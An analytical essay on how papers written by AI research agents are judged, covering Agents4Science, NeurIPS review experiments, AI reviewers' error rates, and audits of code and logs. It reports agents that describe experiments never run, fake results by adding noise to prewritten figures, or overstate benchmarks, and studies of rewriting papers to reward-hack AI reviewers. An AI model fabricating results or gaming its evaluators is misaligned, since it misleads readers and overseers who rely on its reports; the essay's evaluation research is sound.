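Agents4Science 2025, the conference that accepted Trehan and Chopra's paper, avoided the problem of secret or unwelcome submissions because it was only for AI-led research. Researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI organised it, and the conference took papers from all fields of science. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports 315 submissions, of which the organisers rejected 62 as incomplete. Three AI reviewers scored each of the other 253 on a scale of 1 to 6. A human expert who did not see the AI reviews then reviewed each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4, and the organisers accepted 48 after considering both the AI and human reviews.

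That is 19% of the complete submissions, close to the rate at a selective conference. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because no human expert read the 174 papers that the AI reviewers had screened out, and papers competed only against other AI-led work. Agents4Science also had no rebuttal or revision stage.

The three AI reviewers used the same instructions but disagreed widely. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. Their scores had a moderate average correlation of 0.48. On the papers that experts also reviewed, GPT-5 differed from the expert by 0.91 points on average and Gemini by 2.73, more than half of the five-point range. In one case Gemini called a paper groundbreaking and technically flawless, while the human reviewer suspected that the authors had reported only their favourable results.

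Human reviewers liked some of the papers. An economics professor found a simulation of job markets interesting and its results well supported. Reviewers found other papers technically correct but uncreative, and the authors similarly complained that their AI systems overstated weak results and struggled to go beyond familiar experiments. An automatic search for every cited work flagged at least one suspicious reference in about 56% of submissions.

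Agents4Science asked authors how much of each stage AI had done, which makes it more informative about autonomy than an ordinary conference. Authors reported that AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers. The conference accepted about 7 of 59 such papers, or 12%, compared with 21% of the rest. Bianchi and colleagues read this as a sign that better work tended to involve more people. The pattern is only suggestive, because a gap of this size could easily be chance and the authors' estimates of their own contribution may be unreliable.

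Only 16.7% of the accepted papers used a specialised research agent. Most came from people working with general-purpose models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude. People contributed more to hypotheses and experimental design than to other stages of the work. The 48 acceptances are therefore mainly evidence about collaborations between people and AI. The conference published all its submissions with their scores and autonomy levels, so outsiders can study the rejected papers too.

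### Three verdicts on Jr. AI Scientist

One entrant at Agents4Science had its work judged in two other ways. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which is modelled on a new research student. It receives a published paper and its code, looks for a weakness, changes the code until the results beat the original, and writes a paper about the improvement. The team gave it three published papers. It wrote six new papers from each, and a team member who knew the original well picked the best of the six.

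DeepReviewer, a language-model system that reads and scores papers, reviewed the work first. It gave the three chosen papers an average of 5.75 out of 10. Published papers by five other systems, including The AI Scientist and Zochi, averaged between 2.75 and 4.50. All 18 papers averaged 5.30, so the choice of three explains only part of the lead.

The Agents4Science conference, however, rejected papers from an earlier version of the system. Its reviewers found the work technically sound and clearly presented, but objected that the improvements were small, the ideas incremental and the theory shallow, and that the papers compared the new method only with the original. Miyai and colleagues accept all four criticisms and say these mostly apply to the newer papers too. They add that most papers accepted at the conference had human help, so rejection doesn't necessarily mean their system is weak.

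Finally, the team compared the three chosen papers with the code and results. It found no invented references and no test data leaking into the methods. However, the papers described additional experiments that the system had never run, despite instructions not to invent any. These were in secondary analyses, where a reader would be less likely to notice them than in the main results. The papers also drew conclusions that the figures did not support and cited irrelevant work.

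These verdicts cover two versions of the system, so they are not a clean comparison of judges. The conference reviewers raised fair doubts about how much the work mattered, which a check of the code would not have raised. The code check found statements that no one could have confirmed were false from the paper alone. For one of the three originals, DeepReviewer scored at least two unchosen drafts higher than the one the team picked, although those drafts contained more invented numbers and claims.

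### When two committees review the same paper

Even careful reviewers may disagree with each other. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS (then abbreviated NIPS), another leading machine-learning conference, measured how often this happens by splitting the programme committee in two and sending 166 submissions to both halves. *The NIPS Experiment* (2014) reports that the halves disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 25.9%.

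NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that the two committees disagreed on 23% of them. Agreement on rejections keeps that figure down, because both committees rejected most papers. About half of the list of accepted papers would change if the conference ran the review again. The organisers accepted papers that either committee had recommended, unless they found a fatal flaw, and NeurIPS (2021) reports that 92 got in only because of the second review.

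Lu and colleagues use the same experiment to estimate how well one committee's decision predicts the other's. Their figures imply that the second committee accepted 48% of the papers the first had accepted and 17% of those the first had rejected. These rates correspond to a conference that accepts about 25% of submissions, which is a paper's chance with either committee when the other's decision is unknown.

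An acceptance is therefore informative, since it nearly doubles the chance that a second committee would accept the paper. But at a conference like this, that committee would still reject an accepted paper about half the time. Rejections are similarly uncertain, so the two AI Scientist papers that were rejected might have passed with other reviewers. Nobody has run the experiment at the workshop that reviewed them, so these percentages do not directly apply there. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimated the noise in ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025 and simulated a second committee. With three reviews per paper, the disagreement rate matched the 2021 NeurIPS figure, which suggests that decisions at ICLR's main conference are similarly inconsistent.

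Part of the disagreement is a matter of taste. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 programme, attributes the inconsistency to subjective differences in how reviewers assess papers. In 2021, NeurIPS also found cases where one committee noticed a serious fault that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work. When the organisers asked committee members about the split decisions, 45% of the responses supported the respondent's own committee and only 7% supported the other.

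Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary, presumably because reviewers find it harder to agree on which of many good papers are the best. An acceptance at a selective venue is more impressive than one at a workshop, but luck may also have played a larger part in it.

### What reviewers do not check

More reviewers would reduce the noise, but they would not catch a fault that is not visible in the manuscript. Conference reviewers usually read only the manuscript and judge whether the reported experiments support its conclusions, assuming that the experiments took place as described. Some authors supply code, but a reviewer with several papers and a few hours for each seldom has time to run it. All three reviewers could therefore praise a paper's thorough experiments even if one of its ablations was fabricated.

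Reviewers also miss faults that are much easier to check. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) searched more than 17,000 papers from ACL and two related conferences in 2024 and 2025, and found almost 300 with at least one reference to a work that does not exist. Anyone could have caught these references with a web search. Acceptance therefore does not guarantee even that someone has looked up a paper's references, though the affected papers are under 2% of the total and are no sign that review has collapsed.

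Reviewers may be leaving the reading to AI. ICLR 2026 received nearly 20,000 submissions, and Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) says that Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected AI of writing some of the reviews Neubig received. Miryam Naddaf reported in *Nature* that the detection company Pangram Labs classified about 21% of the conference's 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated, and more than half as showing signs of AI use. If such reviews decide whether an agent's paper is accepted, AI has judged the agent without the developer knowing.

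### The same test for people

Defenders of the method can reply that human papers face the same reviewers, and that people also benefit from luck, submit their best work and make mistakes that reviewers overlook. Yamada and colleagues compare their own selection of papers to a professor deciding which students' papers are ready to submit. Authors are not obviously better judges than reviewers. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* reports a 2021 survey of NeurIPS authors, who greatly overestimated their chances of acceptance and often disagreed with their co-authors about the quality of their joint papers.

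Blind peer review can be used to compare large groups of papers even though reviewers make random errors. If reviewers treat AI and human papers alike, those errors average out, and an agent whose papers are accepted as often as people's has matched them on whatever reviewers reward. It would also be unfair to dismiss an AI paper's acceptance as luck while taking a human paper's acceptance at the same venue as proof of quality.

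One acceptance through blind peer review isn't enough to measure an agent's ability. When hiring a researcher, universities usually look at a body of work, hear the person answer questions and ask former colleagues, rather than relying on one workshop paper.

The reply also assumes that a good manuscript is equally strong evidence of good research whether a person or an agent wrote it. People who describe an experiment in detail have usually run it, and they risk their careers if they invent it. When asked for a complete paper, Jr. AI Scientist described experiments it had not run. If agents do this more often than people, equal acceptance rates could hide a difference in how many papers are sound.

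A comparison large enough to average out the luck would take a lot of reviewers' time. Suppose an agent's papers each have a 20% chance of acceptance at a conference that accepts 32% of submissions. A standard statistical test would need about 110 independent submissions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With three reviews per paper and two to four hours per review, reviewers would spend 660 to 1,320 hours, most of them volunteered. Sakana AI says it submitted only three papers to avoid overburdening the reviewers.

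Some researchers object to spending even a few hours reviewing AI-generated papers without being asked. TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025) reports that Sakana AI got permission for its trial, while Intology and Autoscience submitted AI-generated papers to ICLR workshops without telling the conference's leaders. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, a computer scientist at UC San Diego, complained that companies were using reviewers as free evaluators without their consent. Ashwinee Panda, who was organising another ICLR workshop, had turned Sakana AI down. Alexander Doria, co-founder of the AI company Pleias, proposed that a public agency or regulated company run these evaluations for a fee and pay the researchers who do them. Paid reviewers could also spend days on a paper and its code, which is too much to ask of volunteers.

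### New rules and a flood of papers

By 2026 some venues no longer allowed agents' papers to be tested this way. The NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view, required people to write the papers themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The track rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without review because it judged that they had broken this rule, and it asked the people who submitted another 123 for evidence of their own work (NeurIPS, 2026). Its chairs argued that AI-generated text leaves reviewers to do the checking that authors should have done.

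The rule applies to the writing and permits AI in the underlying research, but an end-to-end agent writes its own papers, so a developer could enter this track only by breaking the rule. Rejection under such a rule gives no information about the quality of the research. The main NeurIPS conference has a different policy.

The submissions that agents' papers are compared with are changing as well. Pangram flagged at least 90% of the passages as AI-generated in 11.9% of submissions to the position-paper track in 2025 and 42.7% in 2026. In the evaluations and datasets track, the share rose from 0.8% to 9.3%. These figures depend on how Pangram divides the text. With shorter passages, the 2026 share for position papers falls to 12.7%. Even so, an agent's paper in 2026 competes with many that AI has partly or largely written, so matching the average submission no longer means matching what people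 write on their own.

Outside peer review, arXiv announced in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that from October 2026 each submitter could post only two papers a month, a limit it called a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 that September. At two papers a month, a single submitter would need almost seven years to post all 166 FARS papers. Developers can still publish an agent's complete output on their own sites, as Analemma did, but those who use arXiv will have to choose which papers to post, so its readers will see a less representative sample of the agent's work.

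Agents' papers can also go to specialised venues. *Workshop on End-to-End Autonomous Scientific Research with Robot and AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a NeurIPS 2026 workshop, AutoResearch 2026, with a track for AI-led papers. Authors would have to describe the system, disclose how much people helped, and supply logs, code and prompts. They could ask for AI reviews as well as human ones, and human chairs would make the decisions. The proposal also mentions the AI Scientists Conference, where AI agents run the entire review.

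A venue with such a track solves the problem of consent and gives reviewers the material they need to catch an invented experiment, if they have time to use it. But the test loses some of what attracted developers to blind review, because reviewers know that AI led the work and a separate track doesn't directly compare an agent's papers with those people wrote.

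## Judging by AI reviewers

Conference reviewers can read a few of an agent's papers, but developers often need scores for hundreds, for example to compare several language models in the same scaffold or to find out whether a change to the instructions made the papers better. AI reviewers, language-model systems that read and score papers, make this affordable. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) obtained more than 42,000 AI reviews and rewrote some 4,000 papers for about $29,000, so each review cost less than 70 cents. Human reviewers would have needed about 85,000 hours, at two hours per review.

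### The Automated Reviewer

Lu and colleagues built the Automated Reviewer to grade papers by The AI Scientist. It runs on o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and follows the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines. The model lists the manuscript's strengths and weaknesses, scores its soundness, presentation and contribution, gives an overall score from 1 to 10, and recommends accepting or rejecting the paper. The system produces five of these reviews, then a model writes a meta-review of them and makes the final decision.

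Five reviews from one model are less independent than five reviews from different people. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, had three other models review each paper three times. A model's scores for the same paper had an average standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.3 points out of 10. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that the text of AI reviews of the same paper was more alike than that of human reviews. One model used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22% of the papers. If a model tends to overlook a certain fault, repeating the review will probably not reveal it.

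### How much an acceptance tells

To test the Automated Reviewer, Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with those of ICLR, which publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. They used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 and a second set from 2025, whose decisions could not have been in the model's training data.

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: how often the reviewer accepts papers that the conference accepted, and how often it rejects papers that the conference rejected. Random guessing gives about 50%. The Automated Reviewer's balanced accuracy was 69% on the older papers and 66% on those from 2025. The human figure, from the two committees at NeurIPS 2021, is also 66%.

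Lu and colleagues conclude that the Automated Reviewer performs about as well as people. But it makes very different mistakes:

| | Human committee | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Rejected papers that it accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers that it rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| An acceptance multiplies the odds by | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
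| A rejection divides the odds by | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The last two rows are calculated from the error rates. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance is the chance that a reviewer accepts a paper above the bar, divided by the chance that it accepts one below the bar. Multiplying the prior odds that a paper is above the bar by this ratio gives the odds after an acceptance. For the Automated Reviewer on 2025 papers, the ratio is (1 − 0.17) / 0.52, or about 1.6. For a human committee, it is (1 − 0.52) / 0.17, or about 2.8.

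Suppose an agent writes 100 papers, of which 10 are good enough for the conference. The Automated Reviewer would accept about 8 of the 10 good papers and 47 of the 90 others, so only 15% of the papers it accepted would be good. A human committee would accept about 5 good papers and 15 others, so about a quarter of its accepted papers would be good. Neither verdict is strong evidence about a single paper, but the human committee's is better evidence than the Automated Reviewer's.

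Part of this gap comes from each reviewer's threshold for acceptance. Developers could require a higher score from the Automated Reviewer, which would make its acceptances more informative but also make it reject more good papers. The measured rates are also imprecise. The 52% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, which alone would put the ratio between 1.3 and 2.0.

Lu and colleagues also report that the Automated Reviewer beat human reviewers on F1, 0.67 to 0.49. F1 combines the share of good papers a reviewer accepts with the share of its acceptances that are good, so it depends on the proportion of good papers in the sample. ICLR had accepted 44% of the 2025 sample, while the NeurIPS committees accepted about 25%. A reviewer that accepted everything would score 0.61 on the ICLR sample and 0.40 on the NeurIPS one, so the two F1 scores are not comparable.

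An earlier comparison also made the AI reviewer look better than it was. *The AI Scientist* (2024) tested a version based on GPT-4o on 500 ICLR papers from 2022. The AI reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.18 with the average human score, while the correlation between two individual human reviewers was 0.14. But an average is less noisy than one person's score, so correlations with it tend to be higher. If two human reviewers correlate at 0.14, one should correlate at about 0.21 with the average of three others, slightly above the AI's 0.18.

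In all these tests, a good paper means one that a conference accepted. The 2021 experiment showed how arbitrary such decisions can be, so even a perfect judge of research would disagree with many of them. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the human and AI figures also come from different conferences and papers.

Recent evidence from ICLR is less favourable to AI reviews. Baumann and colleagues studied 8,015 papers from 2026 that had at least one human review and at least one review that detection software had labelled as fully AI-generated. When they paired accepted papers with rejected ones, the accepted paper had the higher average human score in about 82% of pairs, but the higher average AI score in only 71%. The test is imperfect because the reviews influenced the decisions, and the senior researchers making those decisions may have discounted reviews that looked machine-written.

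People wrote the papers in these tests, and the error rates may be different for papers written by agents, which sometimes describe experiments they never ran. If the Automated Reviewer accepted two-thirds of an agent's bad papers instead of half, an acceptance would multiply the odds that the paper is good by only about 1.2.

### Rising scores

To measure progress, Lu and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with models released between 2023 and 2025 and scored the resulting papers with the Automated Reviewer. Newer models produced higher-scoring papers, and release date accounts for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). Each average score covers only three or six papers, but a trend this strong across so many models is very unlikely to be chance.

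They also varied how many experimental steps the system could take, with 30 papers at each of four settings. More steps led to higher scores, but the averages were all roughly between 3.2 and 4 out of 10, far below a weak accept.

Averaging over many papers reduces random error, but not a reviewer's consistent preference for a certain kind of writing. Newer models may write more persuasively as well as run better experiments, and either could contribute to the rise in scores with model release date. Lu and colleagues say this trend strongly implies that future versions will be substantially more capable. They may be right, but the evidence would be stronger if every model had written up the same results, or if people had graded a sample of the papers without knowing which model produced them.

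This objection applies less to the comparison of experimental steps if the same models wrote all the papers. But a paper with more experiments may still look more thorough, whether or not those experiments were sound.

### Papers without experiments

How badly can an AI reviewer go wrong? Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, had GPT-5 write papers on AI topics without running a single experiment. It made up the data, drew figures from them and wrote a complete manuscript. For each paper, it used one of five tactics or all of them together:

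- claiming extraordinary improvements
- choosing comparisons that favoured the new method
- adding precise but meaningless statistics
- polishing the presentation
- hiding a gap in a mathematical proof

Three models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers. Jiang, Feng and colleagues used 200 real ICLR submissions to set two acceptance thresholds. A threshold of 7 came closest to matching the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. Real papers scoring above the lower threshold, 6.67, had at least an even chance of acceptance.

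Papers that claimed extraordinary improvements passed the stricter threshold 67% of the time and the looser one 82%. Papers that used favourable comparisons, the least successful tactic, passed 32% and 49% of the time. At the stricter threshold, the fabricated papers therefore did about as well as real ICLR submissions, or better.

Depending on the tactic, at least one of the three reviewers raised an integrity concern in 31% to 52% of the papers. o3 raised most of these concerns but gave acceptance-level scores to between 26% and 52% of the papers it had flagged. o4-mini, the model behind the Automated Reviewer, flagged fewer than one paper in ten. With three of the six approaches, it gave every paper it flagged an acceptance-level score.

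Asking the reviewers to look for fabrication did not solve the problem. In a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the instruction raised the share of papers flagged by at least one reviewer from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. With this instruction, o3 detected 82% of the fabricated papers but wrongly labeled 45% of the real ones as fabricated. The other two models did no better than guessing.

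The study shows that a paper with no research behind it can earn a high score from an AI reviewer. It had no human reviewers for comparison, so it doesn't establish that AI reviewers are easier to fool than people, who often can't tell from the manuscript alone whether an experiment took place either. The AI reviewers were also 2025 models, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

### The same results in different words

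Most research agents do run experiments, so a more common problem is how much the writing affects the score. Li and colleagues took 120 ICLR submissions that human reviewers had rated from poor to excellent. Two models rewrote each paper in 12 ways, each time changing one of six stylistic features in one direction or the other, with instructions to preserve the methods, results and scientific meaning. Five models then reviewed the originals and the rewrites.

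How the paper presented its evidence mattered most. Emphasising its favourable comparisons raised the overall score by 0.29 points on average, and playing them down lowered it by 0.30. Bolder claims of novelty raised the score by 0.19, while more cautious claims lowered it by 0.35. Simpler or more sophisticated vocabulary made almost no difference.

These are small changes on a ten-point scale, but they can decide borderline cases. The share of papers that received a weak accept or better differed by 13 percentage points between the two ways of presenting the evidence. An agent that describes its results modestly may therefore be rated below one that exaggerates, even if their experiments are equally good. Li and colleagues also gave reviewers stricter instructions not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. This lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but did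 not consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to style.

The size of the increase also depended on which model did the rewriting. Scores rose by 0.38 points when Claude Opus 4.8 applied all six flattering changes at once, but by only 0.03 when GPT-5.5 did. If the choice of writer can change the score of finished research, some of the improvement Lu and colleagues found with newer models could come from how those models write.

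Rewriting a paper to get a higher score from an AI reviewer takes little effort. Baumann and colleagues gave a model the source text of 60 papers and an AI review of each, and asked it to rewrite each paper once. Across several prompts and models, scores rose by 0.45 points on average, at about 25 cents per paper. Some rewrites added interpretations that the experiments did not support.

### Revising against the reviewer

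Many research agents revise their papers using criticism from an AI reviewer. If the same reviewer also gives the final grade, the score may rise because the paper improved or because the agent tailored it to that reviewer.

Yang and colleagues measured the second effect by forbidding any new research. Their agent could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work and discussion, and rephrase the methods, but it could not change the experiments, data, figures, equations or results. In each of up to eight rounds, the agent read the reviews, chose changes that might address them, and submitted the new version to the same reviewer. It kept a version only if the reviews had become more favourable.

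Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points on a 10-point scale, and 75% of papers gained at least one point. In one case, the reviewer gave a paper 3 and complained that it used only two datasets. The agent kept the same two datasets but described them as "complementary data regimes". The reviewer then listed this as a strength and raised the score to 6.

This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to game the reviewer. For comparison, Yang and colleagues ran a revising agent for the same number of rounds without the adversarial goal or the tailored choice of changes. It gained 0.90 points with one reviewer and 0.55 with another. A developer who reports that an agent's papers improved through AI feedback should therefore show that the research improved too.

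The agent in the main experiment sometimes changed the papers' scientific content as well as improving their style. Three people compared 30 original papers with their revised versions, without knowing which was which, and judged that 20 pairs had the same scientific content. The methods and experiments had barely changed, but the conclusions and main claims often had. Part of the gain may have come from claims that went further than the evidence, and a careful reviewer should have marked those claims down.

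Using a different model for the final grade only partly corrects for inflated scores. On a smaller set of papers, revision raised scores by 1.42 points with the reviewer the agent had revised against and by 0.88 with a different one. The gain fell to about 0.57 when the second reviewer came from a different company. Developers should keep the final reviewer out of the revision process and choose one as different as possible from the reviewer used during revision, though some inflation may remain.

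According to Miyai and colleagues, Jr. AI Scientist revised its drafts using the AI reviewers from The AI Scientist, and a different reviewer, DeepReviewer, graded the final papers. This separation makes its high scores more credible, but the system may still have learned habits that both reviewers reward. DeepReviewer was also much harsher than some human reviewers, so their scores can't be compared directly. Its highest score for three papers by The AI Scientist-v2 was 3.25, whereas human reviewers at the ICLR workshop had given one of that system's papers an average of 6.33.

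Rewriting can raise a paper's score only so far. Yang and colleagues found that scores for papers with serious gaps in their experiments levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5. Li and colleagues gave their rewriting models one AI review, and this worked no better than a second rewrite without feedback. The larger gains in Yang and colleagues' study may have come from repeating the process and keeping only the versions the reviewer preferred.

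### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

If many authors write for AI reviewers, the reviewers' situation changes too. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this with game theory. In the model, authors choose between research designed to get accepted and more exploratory research. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and a quick judgement from superficial signs of quality. Either side may use AI.

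In the model, *y* is the share of reviews that are superficial. Writing for acceptance gives an author an advantage of α + β*y*, where α is the advantage when all reviews are careful and β measures how much superficial reviewing adds to it. If α is −1 and β is 4, for example, authors gain by writing for acceptance once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial. Reviewers have a similar threshold. If *x* is the share of authors who write for acceptance, superficial reviewing has an advantage of γ + κ*x*, because a large number of low-effort papers makes careful reading more burdensome.

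When both thresholds lie between 0 and 100%, the community can settle into either of two stable states. In one, careful reviewers reward exploratory work and the reviewing load stays manageable. In the other, authors write for superficial reviewers, who have too many papers to read carefully. No one gains by being the only one to change their behavior, even if everyone would prefer the first state.

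Liu and colleagues suggest careful audits and better rewards for reviewers. In their model, a temporary effort could have a lasting effect if it changed enough people's behavior at once, while the effect of a smaller one would fade. They present the model as a warning about a possible mechanism, not a forecast for any conference. They chose the numbers in their simulations for illustration, so we don't know how close real conferences are to either threshold.

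### AI reviewers as a filter

The Automated Reviewer's error rates suggest that it would be better used to screen out weak papers. Its rejections are more informative than its acceptances, and more informative than a human committee's rejections. In the example of 100 papers with 10 good ones, discarding everything it rejected would leave 55 papers for people to read and lose about two of the good ones. Human experts could then spend their time on papers that are more likely to be good.

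Agents4Science used AI reviewers to decide which papers its human experts would read. The AI reviewers also found mistakes that anyone could confirm, and comments like these are useful even if a reviewer's overall score is not. Bianchi and colleagues report that one reviewer noticed a statistic given as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. All three AI reviewers noticed that the abstract of another paper did not match its contents.

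Baumann and colleagues oppose letting current AI systems write reviews, but they accept that AI may be suitable for tasks people can easily check, such as finding invented references. They cite a survey at the AAAI 2026 conference, which supplied AI reviews alongside human ones. Participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but thought them more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

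An AI reviewer used as a filter should remove weak papers and leave the choice of the best ones to people. Picking the highest-scoring of many drafts favours those that the reviewer overrates, as happened with Jr. AI Scientist, where some higher-scoring drafts contained more invented numbers. The agent also should not have used the same reviewer to revise its drafts.

Developers also need to check the papers that the filter rejects. The Automated Reviewer missed 17% of good human papers, and it might miss a larger share of an agent's good papers if their ideas are more unusual. If people read a random sample of 30 rejects and found none worth keeping, they could be fairly confident that good papers made up no more than about 12% of all the rejects.

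## Checking a paper against its code, logs and sources

An auditor compares the paper with the run's code and logs and with earlier research to find faults that reading the paper alone would not reveal. This takes longer than an ordinary review and produces a list of which statements are supported and which are not, rather than a quality score.

### How an audit works

Suppose an agent has written the paper on learning-rate warmup, and the auditor has its plan, code, result files and logs. The auditor first checks that each value in the paper's tables appears in a result file, and that running the code again produces roughly the same value. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, score an agent's final program five times. They accept the reported score if it differs from the new average *s̄* by no more than 1% or 3*σ*/|*s̄*|, whichever is larger, where *σ* is the standard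 deviation of the five scores. The auditor also needs to know which code produced each table. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit in which authors supply this information for every experimental figure and table in the main text. An AI agent then runs the code where it can and lists the results it could not verify.

Next, the auditor compares the paper's description of the method with the code. If the warmup paper says that the learning rate rose over the first 1,000 steps, the training script should raise it over those steps. *Beyond the Text* (2026) lists common mismatches, such as code that generates artificial data when the paper names a real dataset, or settings that appear in the paper but not in the code. Reading the code can also reveal that an agent wrote invented numbers into a result file, which the first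 check would miss because the paper's tables would match the file.

The auditor then checks the planned experiments against those that ran. Training a model normally leaves a log of its progress, so if a comparison in the paper has no log, the agent may never have run it. The auditor can also use the plan and the logs to find experiments that the agent ran but left out of the paper, perhaps because they went badly.

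To check the citations, the auditor looks up each title, author and identifier in databases such as Semantic Scholar and Crossref. All three must belong to the same paper, because an invented title can be listed with a real paper's identifier. The cited work should also support the sentence that cites it, which takes much longer to check.

Finally, the auditor searches the literature for the idea itself. This is the hardest step, since earlier researchers may have used different words for the same method, and finding no match doesn't prove the idea is new.

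Some published audits cover only part of this. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) reports that a check of function names, settings, citation files and reported scores found no substantive mismatch, but cautions that such a check does not replace checking the paper's claims one by one. Outsiders can check only what developers release, and Ding and colleagues found that this often leaves out the traces or seeds needed to reproduce a run.

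### An early audit of The AI Scientist

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (February 2025), Beel, Kan and Baumgart reported an independent test of the first version of The AI Scientist. They gave it a small program that predicts film ratings, two starting ideas, and the goal of making such programs use less energy. The system added ten ideas of its own.

Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. One experiment was supposed to test four values of a setting but used only the first, so the results could not answer the question. The papers cited a median of five works, and one still contained the placeholder text "Conclusions Here". The system's own AI reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers, but it missed the most serious faults.

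Beel and colleagues used one dataset, one research area and a model from May 2024, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how often current agents fail. A careful reader would have noticed many of the faults in the agent's papers. Papers by newer agents look much more professional, so readers are less likely to suspect that something is wrong.

### ResearchArena

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, from May 2026, describes ResearchArena, a simple scaffold that gives general-purpose agents short guidelines and lets them carry out a whole research project. The agents were Claude Code (running the model Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (K2.5). Each agent worked on 13 computer science topics, from operating systems to computer vision, and attempted each topic three times. They produced 117 papers for a total of about $1,000.

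The researchers evaluated every paper in three ways. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI reviewer that scores papers on ICLR's scale of 0 to 10, read only the manuscript. The three agents then reviewed all the papers, including their own, with read-only access to the code, logs and results. Finally, two of the researchers examined each paper together with its artifacts and reviews.

Scored on the manuscript alone, Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, level with the average ICLR 2025 submission at 5.42. The researchers estimated the ICLR figure from 100 accepted and 100 rejected papers, weighted to match the conference's acceptance rate. They also scored 102 FARS papers, which averaged 5.06, compared with 4.93 for Codex and 4.24 for Kimi Code. ResearchArena's papers cost about $9 each, while a FARS paper cost more than $1,000.

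However, the Stanford reviewer barely separates accepted ICLR papers from rejected ones, giving them average scores of 5.59 and 5.34. Human reviewers gave the same papers 6.54 and 5.02, though that gap is partly built in because ICLR based its decisions on those reviews. Still, if the Stanford reviewer's scores roughly follow a bell curve, they vary so widely that it would rate a random accepted paper above a random rejected one only about 60% of the time. An average of 5.45 is therefore weak evidence that Claude Code's papers are as good as typical submissions.

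The same reviewer's written comments were less favourable to the agents. The researchers read each review and labelled it as a recommendation to accept or reject. By these labels, the reviewer recommended accepting 76% of the accepted ICLR papers, 52% of the rejected ones, 41% of Claude Code's, 22% of FARS's, 13% of Codex's and 5% of Kimi Code's. Claude Code's papers had a higher average score than the rejected human papers but were recommended less often, though with only 39 papers the difference in recommendations could be chance.

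| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with artifacts | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers whose results or settings did not match the artifacts | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few or too narrow experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers that departed from the planned experiments | 18% | 21% | 33% |
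| Experiments planned per paper | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |

Scores fell for all three agents when the reviewers could see the artifacts, but the artifacts may not explain the whole drop because the reviewers and their instructions had changed too. Codex gave the 117 papers an average score of 2.89 and Kimi Code gave them 5.69, a difference several times larger than the drop. If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer, Claude Code's papers would have averaged 6.2, higher than their manuscript-only score. A better test would have the same reviewers score each paper with and without the artifacts.

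The researchers' own inspection is stronger evidence, because anyone can check these faults in the files they released. One Kimi Code paper, about adapting image classifiers to new conditions, was not based on a real experiment. Its code added random variation to prewritten performance figures so that the results looked like measurements from repeated runs. A Claude Code paper on compilers reported tests on 87 benchmarks, but the released files supported only 20. The percentages for references include real works with incorrect bibliographic details, not only works that don't exist.

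AI reviewers do not always make good use of the artifacts. They gave the Kimi Code paper an average score of 2.67 but gave the compiler paper 5.33, well above Claude Code's average. The reviewers were told to automatically reject any paper whose numbers did not match the results, yet at least one of the three must have given the compiler paper a 6 or higher.

Codex's low mismatch rate came partly from attempting less. It planned about half as many experiments as Claude Code and often described its papers as pilot studies. Kimi Code planned the most experiments but spent the least time on a project, about four hours on average compared with Claude Code's 13.

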